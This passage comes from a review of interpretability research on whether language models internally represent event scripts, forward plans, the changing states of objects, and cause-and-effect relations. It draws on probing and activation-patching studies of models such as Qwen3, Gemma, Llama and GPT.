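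For scripts, this distinction matters less than it does for planning. A restaurant script should supply a record that Anna has sat down but not ordered, even if the model keeps that record only to predict the next word. A model can therefore have scripts without planning ahead, and finding breadcrumbs is not evidence against scripts.

#### A stricter definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers shouldn't infer planning from decodability at all. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model would not need a plan. They require an internal representation of a future word or concept that does two things:

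- It causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write an earlier context that suits the word (backward planning).

If a model is writing a story that ends with Anna unable to pay, forward planning would mean that the model internally represents this ending early on, and that this representation helps produce the ending. In backward planning, the same representation would also lead the model to mention, several sentences before the ending, that she left her wallet in another coat.

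Hanna and Ameisen tested much shorter plans in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

To see why, the researchers broke the models' activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching off such features made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" more likely where the models had been wrong. Changing random features never helped. These results meet both conditions, although the plan reaches only two words ahead.

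Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. Earlier research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" before starting the second line, and that this selection also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models also plan rhymes. When they changed rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model ended the second line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this change, it rhymed successfully about 60% of the time.

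But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it more likely. Under the same steering, the model reached the new rhyme about as often from its original second line as from the one it wrote while steered. Most of the evidence therefore pointed to forward planning without backward planning, although in a few couplets the larger models did seem to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

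#### Where the rhyme information is

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at more than ten sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, using couplets with lines ending in rhymes such as "fright" and "night". In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than word frequency did, so the models carried information about upcoming words much further when the task required it.

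Ma and Rui then copied in hidden states from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, doing this at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. The effect appeared around layer 30, just as the same intervention at the last word of the first line stopped working, so the information had moved from that word to the line break. Changing only five attention heads worked nearly as well, at 57%.

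In every other model, changing the line break had almost no effect, even when the probe did well at that position, but changing the last word of the first line did have an effect. These models apparently compute the rhyme only when it is due, using the word that determines it. This matches the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen3, where attention returns to the end of the first line as the second line nears its end.

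It also helps interpret the steering failure in Jung and colleagues' study. Jung and colleagues used a Gemma 4 model of similar size, and Gemma 3 was the only family that Ma and Rui found to use the information decodable at the line break. So there is little reason to think that Gemma models in general ignore information about what comes next. However, Ma and Rui tested only whether the rhyme changed, so their Gemma result is evidence of forward planning, not backward planning.

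#### Plans that depend on the task

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, instead of probing for particular words. They then measured how much information the code for the text so far contained about the code for what came later. They applied this method to artificial grammars, path-finding problems and natural text.

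The models' states held information about more distant tokens when a task required looking further ahead, but this information was concentrated near the next token when the task was mainly a matter of local grammar. The states also held some information about correct continuations that the models did not write.

This last finding could be useful for scripts because Schank's scripts have branches. Before Anna pays, a model with a restaurant script might keep both paying at the table and paying at the counter available. But the measure, like a probe, captures shared information without showing whether the model uses it. A path-finding problem also lists its branches, while a reader has to supply those of a restaurant visit from memory.

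### A model's place in an everyday script

No published study seems to have trained a probe to read a language model's place in a named everyday script, such as a restaurant visit or a load of laundry. None seems to have edited that place either, though this is harder to rule out. The closest studies measured other things. Nour and colleagues read the stage of a routine, but from separate statements by people. Jung and colleagues used a model's own hidden states, but their stories followed no particular script. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to estimate, to the nearest tenth, how far a model had got through a written chain of reasoning. That is a position in a text, which a model could track by counting tokens. The signal also weakened as the texts got longer.

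As a result, nobody knows whether a model that can put the steps of a restaurant visit in order also keeps a record of the current step while reading about a visit. It is also unclear whether such a record would follow the order of events or only the order of sentences, and whether the records for different scripts would have anything in common.

Researchers could answer much of this by inserting a neutral sentence, such as "Anna looked out of the window", before Anna orders, between ordering and eating, or after she pays. They would keep the length of the preceding text the same and train a probe to predict the stage of the meal from the hidden states at the end of that sentence. Half the stories would begin with a later event and go back to an earlier one, so that counting sentences would give the wrong stage. The researchers could separate stage from vocabulary by adapting experiments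 on human memory that give different schemas the same content.

In the editing half of the experiment, the researchers would copy the model's state at the neutral sentence from a story in which Anna has paid into one in which she has not. If the model uses that state, Anna should get up and leave in the continuation instead of asking for the bill. If she still asks for the bill, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model could be looking back for any mention of payment. Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested similarly went back to the original rhyme word when they needed it. The researchers would therefore also have to edit the states at the sentences that describe ordering, eating and paying.

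## Tracking what each event changes

When Anna pays for her soup, the restaurant gets some of her money and she no longer owes anything. These changes affect what she can do next. She can leave without trouble, but she can't tip if she has spent her last note. A system that had the steps in the right order but lost track of their effects might have her pay twice. Researchers use the term "state tracking" for keeping an up-to-date record of where things are and what condition they are in.

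### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an influential early claim that language models internally track what each event changes, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They trained two existing models, BART and T5, further on descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them, and on text-based games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They then froze the models and trained a linear probe to read the final contents of each beaker from the models' internal representations of the words that had first described it.

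The probe got 75% of the beakers right in both models, and it got every fact right for 95 to 97% of the objects in the games. Guessing that nothing had changed would have scored 63% on the beakers and 74% on the objects.

They also took a text where someone drains the first beaker and replaced its hidden states for the description of the second beaker with those from a text where someone drains the second. If those states record the contents, the model should write instructions that treat both beakers as empty. T5 did so in 75% of cases, compared with 29 to 38% without the replacement.

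Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the beaker result. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most of the beakers that the probe had to read were still in their initial state. Many others ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". These two easy groups made up 87.6% of the cases, and the probe scored 86.8% on them. On the remaining cases, which required combining the initial contents with later changes, it scored 3.1%.

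The intervention has a similar weakness, because both beakers had simply been drained. It is good evidence that the models use an internal sign that a beaker is empty, but it doesn't show that they can work out a beaker's contents after several changes.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a replacement in which no single word reveals the answer. It has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and up to 12 operations that put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. Here is a shortened example:

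| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The model then has to complete "Box 1 contains the". There are at least two ways to get this right. One is to go through the table row by row, updating a record of all the boxes after each sentence. If $S_t$ is the state after event $e_t$, then

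$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, e_t)$$

The other is to do nothing until the question names a box, and then gather whatever the text says about it. If $I_b$ is the set of objects first described as being in box $b$, $A_b$ the objects that someone later added and $R_b$ the objects that someone took out, the contents are

$$C_b = (I_b \cup A_b) \setminus R_b$$

For Box 1 this gives the peach, the watch and the apple, and for Box 2 it gives the clock. These answers match the last row of the table, but a system that works this way never has to represent the rows in between. It will give the wrong answer if an object leaves a box and later returns, because the formula doesn't depend on which move happened last.

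In 2023 most models failed the task by either method. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the initial contents, while GPT-3.5 still listed a box's exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to that box. They suggested that code made the difference, since GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of it as well as on ordinary text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models. Both studies report results by the number of operations that affected the box, because a model can get an untouched box right just by copying its initial contents.

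### Looking for a running record

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for signs of each strategy inside CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, two open models from Meta. Their probes read the hidden state at the final "the" of "Box 1 contains the", just before the model answers. For each of 100 objects they trained three kinds of probe:

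- A global probe predicts which box the object is in, if any.
- A local probe predicts whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- A mention probe predicts whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

On objects that appeared in the text, the global probes for CodeLlama never reached an accuracy of 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, and the mention probes also did well. So the model's state just before the answer contains a lot about the box in question and which objects the text has mentioned, but little about what the other boxes contain. The global probes for Llama also did poorly.

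The 0.9 for the local probes makes them look better than they are, though. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a probe that always answers no will be right six times out of seven, or 0.86. It is more informative that the best local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually in it. The local probes still clearly do better than the global ones, but the gap is smaller than 0.3 against 0.9 suggests.

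Tang and colleagues also looked for a record of each box's contents in two other places. The first was the end of each operation, where a model might store the new contents for later use. Probes there found only 29% of the objects in CodeLlama and 51% in Llama, and most of the objects the probes assigned to a box were not in it. The second was the series of layers that process the question, where a model might apply the changes one at a time. Earlier contents should then be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant facts in parallel when the question arrives.

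The probe results call for caution partly because the models were doing the task poorly. The probes ran on bare text, without instructions or worked examples. In this set-up, CodeLlama listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 13% of the time after one change, and Llama was right about 29% of all boxes. With two worked examples, Llama reached 91%. A model that does the task well might represent the boxes' contents better than one that mostly fails. The test across layers partly addresses this problem because it used only cases that the models got right.

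### Finding an object when the question comes

How, then, does a model get from "Box 1" to "watch"? Tang and colleagues traced the route for put operations with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another. They were following *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which had identified groups of attention heads that find the contents of boxes when nothing changes. Researchers label the four groups A to D, starting from the answer, so the information passes through them in reverse order:

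1. Group D works at the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1". It reads the phrase and records the watch's place in the order in which objects appear in the text.
2. Group C works at the box number in the question. It attends to the earlier mention of Box 1 and picks up that place.
3. Group B works at the final "the". It attends to the box number in the question and passes the place on.
4. Group A also works at the final "the", but in later layers. It uses the place to find the watch in the text, and makes the word "watch" more likely.

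The heads that handle objects from the initial description overlap with the previous set in groups A and B but hardly at all in C and D. Tang and colleagues could still swap the D heads of one set for those of the other with little loss, so the D heads in both sets seem to do the same job.

Along most of this route, the model carries a location in the text, much like a page number in an index. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of arrangement in Llama-3-70B and called it a lookback. The model stores an address next to a piece of information that may be useful later. When it is needed at a later word, the model forms a matching pointer there, and attention uses the match to fetch the information.

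Their stories are set in a busy restaurant, where two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the correct answer is "coffee". Prakash and colleagues replaced the state of the last token with the corresponding state from a second story, whose answer was "tea". When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer had the same position in the first story as tea had in the second, so the state in those layers evidently held a pointer to a position and not yet the name of a drink.

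Prakash and colleagues point out that a model reading a story cannot predict which questions will follow, so it makes sense to store information where it can be retrieved later instead of computing every possible answer in advance. This is the binding problem at the scale of a whole story, and the models' solution relies heavily on position, as did the sentence representations that McCoy and colleagues studied.

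### The tag for removed objects

A system that gathers facts on demand can handle additions easily, because it only has to find them. Removals are harder, because "Remove the jar from Box 2" mentions the jar again, and the model then has to leave it out of the answer.

Tang and colleagues first compared how "jar" ranked among possible answers with and without this sentence. When the question was about Box 2, the sentence lowered its rank relative to the other objects. Removing an object from a different box also lowered its rank, though by less. This suggested that the models mark an object as removed without properly tracking which box it was removed from.

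To find the mark, Tang and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it or had never been there. The probes could detect this both at the word "jar" and at the box number. They then erased the information at each position in turn. Erasing it at "jar" made CodeLlama include the jar in its answers again, but erasing it at the box number did not. So the model relied on the cruder mark on the object, even though the information at the box number was more useful because it showed which object had left which box.

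In the original box task this shortcut gives no wrong answers, because there is only one of each object. Anything removed from one box is therefore gone from all of them. Tang and colleagues worked out three situations in which the tag should cause mistakes, and wrote 300 texts for each. The middle columns show how often the models wrongly left the object out, and the last two how often erasing the tag in those failed cases brought it back:

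| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama | Errors, Llama 70B | Repaired, CodeLlama | Repaired, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

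This is the best evidence for the tag, because the account predicted errors that the original task could not have revealed. The same approach could help audit a model. The second row is more convincing than the first. Its instruction about the pill is fine, while the first row's instruction about the hat makes no sense as written, and a person might also assume that the speaker meant Box 3.

Erasing the tag fixed only some of the errors, and the published figures are for whichever layer worked best. It helped least with CodeLlama's errors about the peach, where the model also has to track that the "put" event came after the "remove" event. Llama 70B made almost no errors there, so it must track order to some extent. Its 50% repair rate is based on only about three errors.

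Restaurants have many duplicate objects, such as menus. If the waiter takes away the menu from the next table, Anna still has hers. A model that relied on a tag like CodeLlama's could lose track of Anna's menu, even though the story is clear.

### Better than people at following objects

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. The study tested people and models on short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The question is where the key is.

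The stories came in five levels of difficulty, from one object that stays put to four objects in four places. Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people on only the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to name the place or choose between two options. The models also named the place, and in a second task the researchers checked which of two continuations the models gave a higher probability, such as Sophia later taking the key from the box or from the basket.

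| Result | Naming the place | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| People, overall | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| People, easiest level | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| People, hardest level they saw | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | near 100% at every level | near 100% at every level |

People were less accurate when they had more to keep track of, but their accuracy did not depend reliably on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Among the smaller models, Pythia's accuracy on the two-option task rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and had reached human level by 410 million. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points. This rules out the simplest association account, in which a model predicts that the key is in the box because it associates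 keys with boxes.

If anything, the human scores are slightly too high, because Drożdż and Heilbron excluded people who scored below 50% on a task. But the models have some advantage, because their attention heads can return to any word of the story while they answer, whereas people under time pressure must rely much more on memory. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison on their own task would let people reread the text.

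This difference also explains how a model can answer so well without a running record. In all the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron give, the answer is in the last sentence that mentions the object. Sophia's key, for example, went to the box, whatever happens to the photo. A model that gathers facts on demand needs only one successful look back, however many other objects there are. Someone who updates a mental picture while reading has to keep track of every object, which gets harder as the number of objects grows.

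The box task is much stricter, because the model has to list everything in a box, and the items may have been added in different sentences. This probably explains much of why earlier studies found reliable tracking only in far larger models trained on code. The new study can't show that code is unnecessary, since the training data for Pythia and OLMo include some code. Drożdż and Heilbron also acknowledge that they tested only the models' outputs, so they can't identify the method that produces them.

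### Records the tests could have missed

A model could also spread its record of the world over many tokens, and a probe at the final "the" would then miss it. The earlier work on text-based games gives this idea some support, since Li, Nye and Andreas could read an object's state almost as well from the words for a different object as from its own.

However, their models, BART and T5, had an advantage over most current ones because they process the input text in both directions. The hidden states of the words that introduce a beaker can therefore reflect what happens to it later. A model that reads from left to right computes those states before it reaches the later events and never revises them, so any update has to go into the states of later words. Tang and colleagues checked several of the obvious places, but not every combination of them. A probe that read all the tokens together also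 would not settle whether the model tracks the changes, because a powerful enough probe could work out the contents of the boxes itself from the full text.

Tang and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model may not need to keep a record, because each operation in their texts names the objects it affects. If an instruction is "move the apple", a model can find the apple later without having recorded what was in the box.

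Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used an instruction that names boxes but not the objects in them. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the instruction is to swap the items of Boxes S and R. A model that updates its record would represent the new arrangement straight after this sentence. Oh and Demberg tested this by changing the hidden state at the full stop after the swap and, for comparison, at the colon just before the answer. Changing it at the full stop had only a limited effect, on the queried box, while changing it at the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three boxes.

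The models apparently keep the original pairs unchanged and apply the swap only when they are asked a question. When asked about Box R, they look up Box S and find the sock where the text first mentioned it. This pattern held in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

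So the explicit names can't be the whole explanation. But a single swap needs only one redirection, and a long series of swaps would be much harder to resolve at the end. Kim and Schuster tested something close to such a series, using an instruction to move the contents of one box to another. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards that of their baseline as the changes added up, as one would expect if the model worked out their effects only when it reached the question.

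### Models trained to track states

Perhaps ordinary language models don't keep a running record because their training seldom requires one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the new arrangement after each one. The models learned to do this well, so a network of this kind can have the right state available at every step.

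They did not do it by updating the previous state, though. Suppose that someone rearranges three cups, A, B and C, by swapping the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again, and finally the first and third. Going step by step gives

$$ABC \to BAC \to BCA \to CBA \to ABC$$

One can instead combine the swaps in pairs before looking at the cups. The first two swaps together move the first cup to the end and every other cup one place to the left. The last two together move every cup back one place to the right, so the cups end up where they started. This takes two rounds of combining instead of four steps. Each round doubles the number of steps that a combination covers, so 100 rearrangements take only seven rounds.

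Li, Guo and Andreas found this doubling pattern from layer to layer, using both probes and patching. Some models also used a shortcut, first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. None of the models showed any sign of step-by-step updating. A good reason for this is that each layer works only from the results of the one below, so updating step by step would require a separate layer for every update. A model with several dozen layers would run out partway through a long story.

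A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back, as models that reason before answering do. A recent model that writes "Box 1 now has the peach and the watch" is keeping a running record in the text rather than internally. None of the experiments on models' internals allowed this, and all of them used models much weaker than the current best.

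*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a model that did represent the states in between. The model, which has 350 million parameters, was trained on short programs for steering a robot around a grid. It was given the grid at the start and end of each program but never in the middle, but probes could still read the intermediate grids from its hidden states. To check that the probes were not computing these grids themselves, Jin and Rinard also trained probes to read the grids that would have resulted if the commands had meant something else. The probes read the real grids more accurately, so that accuracy must have come partly from the model.

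The robot's position affects which command is likely to come next, so representing it helps the model at every step. In the box texts, the contents of a box matter little until someone asks about them. Ordinary stories are probably closer to the robot case. Whether Anna has paid affects what she is likely to do in almost every sentence that follows. This gives a model some reason to keep that fact readily available, even if it doesn't do the same for most others.

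Stories also leave many changes unstated. "Move the apple to Box 1" states its effect, but "Anna paid" leaves out that the restaurant now has the money. If someone later asks who has it, the model can't use attention to retrieve the answer from an earlier sentence. It has to infer the effect from what it has learned about paying, either at the word "paid" or only when the question comes. Among these studies, the text-based games come closest to testing this, because picking up the only key in a chest leaves the chest empty even if the text doesn't state this.

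## Cause and effect between events

Anna orders, the waiter serves her, and she pays. A model can learn this sequence from text without learning what connects the steps, because three different relations can put events in the same order:

| Relation | Example | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| One step usually precedes another | The waiter serves Anna before she pays | At many counters people pay first, and their food still comes |
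| One step is required for another | The waiter has to serve Anna before she can eat | Without the soup she can't eat it, but getting it doesn't make her eat |
| One step brings another about | Anna's order leads the waiter to serve her | The order sets the cook and the waiter to work |

A required step is a precondition. One common way to define a causal effect is to imagine that someone steps in and either makes event $A$ happen or prevents it, leaving everything else alone:

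$$\Delta = P(B \mid do(A)) - P(B \mid do(\text{not } A))$$

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2024), in *COLD*, use this kind of definition to separate causal links from merely temporal ones in scripts for everyday activities. Suppose Anna's order causes the waiter to bring a spoon and then the soup. The spoon's arrival is a good sign that soup is coming, but the soup will still come if someone takes the spoon away, so $\Delta$ is about zero. *Towards a Benchmark for Causal Business Process Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) includes questions with this pattern, in which three activities happen in sequence but the first causes both of the others.

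The formula doesn't distinguish preconditions from causes in the stronger sense, because removing the soup would also stop Anna from eating it. Most of the studies below use "causal" broadly enough to cover both.

### When a story leaves out the earlier step

Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of whether models fill in a missing precondition, in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*. They wrote 21 stories about everyday activities, each in three versions. In one story, a woman decides to bake a cake and eventually adds star-shaped sprinkles. Earlier, she gets the cake decorations (stated), there aren't any (negated), or the story doesn't mention them (omitted). On average, 74 words separate the two events.

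The omitted version tests script defaults. Someone who knows how people bake cakes will assume that the decorations came from somewhere, so the sprinkles should be about as easy to process as in the stated version. Only the negated version overrides this default. If processing depended on word association instead, sprinkles should be most surprising in the omitted version, because the other two versions both mention cake decorations.

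Hong and colleagues had 251 people read three stories each, one passage at a time, and timed them. They also measured surprisal in more than 30 models, up to GPT-3.5. These are the differences at the later event, converted from their log-scale estimates, for people and two of the models:

| Comparison | People's reading time | GPT-3.5's surprisal | GPT-3 Curie's surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated against stated | +23% | +80% | +26% |
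| Omitted against stated | +4% (not significant) | +68% | +58% |
| Negated against omitted | +19% | +8% (not significant) | −21% |

Reading time and surprisal are different quantities, so only the pattern within each column matters. People's reading times followed the pattern that the script account predicts. For Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, surprisal was highest in the omitted version, as association predicts. GPT-3.5's surprisal rose in response to the contradiction, but it was about as high for the omitted version as for the negated one. None of the seven models that Hong and colleagues kept for this comparison showed the human pattern.

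Good prediction may explain part of this result. A writer who mentions buying decorations will probably mention using them, while many stories about cakes never mention sprinkles. A model with a good baking script could therefore still assign sprinkles a lower probability when nothing has led up to them. It is harder to explain this way why the models gave sprinkles no higher probability in the omitted version than in the negated one. But Michaelov and colleagues found that related words can distort these probabilities. A fairer test would mention decorations in all three versions, perhaps by having a neighbour talk about hers.

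The evidence is also old and fairly limited. The study left out GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that if they had corrected for testing so many models, only one version of GPT-3.5 would still have reliably detected the contradictions. Getting decorations is also only a precondition for adding sprinkles, not a cause of it.

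### Which steps a recipe needs in order

Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked models about preconditions directly in *CAT-BENCH*. They took 57 recipes for which annotators had already drawn diagrams, with arrows showing how the steps feed into one another. One step depends on another if a path of arrows connects them. From these diagrams they made 2,840 yes/no questions, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" Half of the questions were about steps that could go in either order.

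They tested nine models, including the three below. The score is F1 averaged over the two kinds of question, and guessing would get about 0.50:

| Model | Answer only | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Most models predicted too many dependencies. When GPT-4o answered without an explanation, it correctly answered no for 19% of the independent pairs. It may have treated any step printed earlier as one that had to come first. To test this, Lal and colleagues swapped the two independent steps in the recipe and repeated the question. The correct answer was still no, but GPT-4o gave the same answer both times in only 48% of cases, or 58% when it also had to give an explanation.

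The gain from explanations is odd because the models wrote them after answering, so they could not have used them to reach the answer. Asking for an explanation must have changed the answer in some other way. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 when it explained before answering. But o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, got the best score, 0.80.

Some of the models' errors may be errors in the answer key. In one published example, from a recipe for strawberry shortcakes, one step is to beat cream until it begins to thicken and another is to add sugar and beat until stiff peaks form. Lal and colleagues treat these steps as independent, reasoning that the sugar goes into the dough. But it is whipped cream that forms stiff peaks, so the sugar step almost certainly has to come second. One example can't show how common such mistakes are.

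All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Rahmani and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol usually writes workable procedures, which have to respect preconditions. But a model can do that by following the usual order, without having learned which parts of the order matter. Only questions about steps that could be swapped will show whether it has.

### Where a model settles on the next step

In *Towards Quantifying Commonsense Reasoning with Mechanistic Insights* (Joshi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), some of the researchers behind *COLD* looked inside a model as it answered questions about everyday scripts. For each of 37 activities, such as planting a tree or going bowling, they merged about 100 people's descriptions into a diagram and generated questions from it. For example, if someone planting a tree has gone to the nursery and bought a sapling, should they next take it home or refill the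 hole with the remaining dirt? On a sample of these questions, people were right 95% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 94%. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged about 61% over all the activities.

The researchers chose 200 questions that phi-2 had answered correctly. For each, they wrote a partner question with the same two options but a different list of completed steps, so that the other option was correct. They then copied the output of one layer at a time from the original question into its partner and measured the direct effect on the answer. Copying any of the first 20 layers changed little. Copying later layers moved phi-2 towards the original answer. For the bowling questions, the effect was largest in layer 26, and other activities showed a similar pattern.

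This result locates the layers that write phi-2's choice into its output, but it doesn't show where the model stores event knowledge. By layer 26 the model may represent little more than the letter of the option it has chosen, and any multiple-choice question could produce the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues themselves call the result a weak signal.

It also concerns the order of steps, not what causes them. In the diagrams, an arrow links two steps if at least one person listed one directly after the other. The wrong options came from distant parts of the same activity, so a model would do well with only information about which steps usually follow each other.

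### A signal that the answer does not reflect

Models may contain causal information that their answers don't express. Ding and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Causal Tongue-Tie* using questions from CLadder, a public test of causal reasoning. Some CLadder questions include premises that contradict common sense, such as "smoking prevents lung cancer", and the model has to answer yes or no based on those premises.

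Ding and Zhang trained probes on questions that agree with common sense and tested them on 80 that contradict it. In Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the answer that the stipulated facts support with an accuracy of at least 0.969. The models' own yes/no answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525. Several controls rule out simple explanations for the gap:

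- The correct answer was yes for 47.5% of the questions, so always giving the same answer would score about half.
- The probes did not depend on a lucky choice of layer. In two layers that Ding and Zhang fixed in advance, they still scored at least 0.919.
- Sending the intermediate hidden states straight to the model's output step gave balanced accuracies of 0.500 to 0.583, so the probes were not just reading a finished answer early.
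- Probes trained on arbitrary labels averaged only 0.64 to 0.69. That is still above chance, probably because some pairs of causes and effects appeared in both the training and the test questions.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the supported answer but rely on common sense instead when they reply. Their figures don't fit the claim about common sense. In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 50% of the questions that contradict common sense and 54% of those that agree with it. A model relying on common sense should have done well on the second group. DeepSeek and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen answered yes to all 80 questions, which looks more like a failure to process the questions than reliance on common sense.

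#### What the probe may be reading

The probe could also have been accurate without using the stipulated facts. Its examples came in pairs, with one question asking whether $c$ causes $e$ and the other whether $e$ causes $c$. A probe could separate these by detecting which event the question presents as the cause, or some other feature of its wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels are partly confounded with the format of the question.

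They built six groups of 24 stricter questions to deal with this. In some groups one event directly causes the other, while in others the two events share a cause, like the spoon and the soup, or merely occur together. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's stated answers were both right every time, so there is no gap between them on the best-controlled questions.

The probes were also sensitive to wording. With an earlier template, the probe for the same model classified all 20 common-cause questions as direct causation. When Ding and Zhang wrote the questions in five ways, including a Chinese version, a probe trained on one wording averaged only 0.672 on the others. Probes did better on a separate set of questions with made-up words, scoring 0.84 and 0.91 on its two parts at layer 24, the best layer tested. At layer 16, the scores were 0.51 and 0.61.

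The form of the question also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when asked directly whether one thing caused another, but 0.988 when choosing between the arrows $c \to e$ and $e \to c$. The model can evidently express the causal direction in some form. But smoking affects cancer both in reality and in the stipulated world, so the model could choose the right arrow in that example without accounting for the contradiction. The right arrow also seems to have always been option A, which makes a high score easier to get.

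#### Erasing, pushing and replacing the signal

To find out whether the model uses this signal, Ding and Zhang intervened on Qwen2.5-7B. They first found the main direction in which the hidden states for commonsense questions differ from those for the same questions reversed. For each pair, they measured how different the model's predictions were using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

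$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ after the original and the reversed question. They then tried three interventions:

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction | Divergence falls by 96.3% (30 pairs) | A random direction raises it by 0.7% |
| Push the state along the direction | Accuracy changes by no more than 2.5 points (80 questions) | Random directions do no better |
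| Replace the whole state with one from a commonsense question that the model got right | 24 of 42 wrong answers become right | A state from a random question corrects 13 |

Erasing the direction was bound to make the model treat commonsense questions and their reversals more alike, because the direction was defined as the main difference between them. Still, erasing a direction found in the same way from nonsense questions reduced the divergence by only 31.7%, so removing an arbitrary difference between questions isn't enough. Neither figure shows whether the model's answers got worse.

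Pushing along the direction tests more directly whether it controls the answer, and this test found no clear effect. With 80 questions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

Replacing the whole state corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but this is very weak evidence of causal knowledge. Ding and Zhang made the change after the last layer, where the state goes straight to the output step, so the model would just give the answer to the other question. With only two possible answers, that answer could easily be right about half the time by chance. Random states did worse. Ding and Zhang attribute this to a tendency to produce "yes", when most of the wrong answers needed to become "no".

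These experiments do support the narrower point that a poor yes/no score can't show that a model lacks causal information, because the same model may answer well when the question takes another form. This caution applies to *CAT-BENCH*, where asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's score by 0.21.

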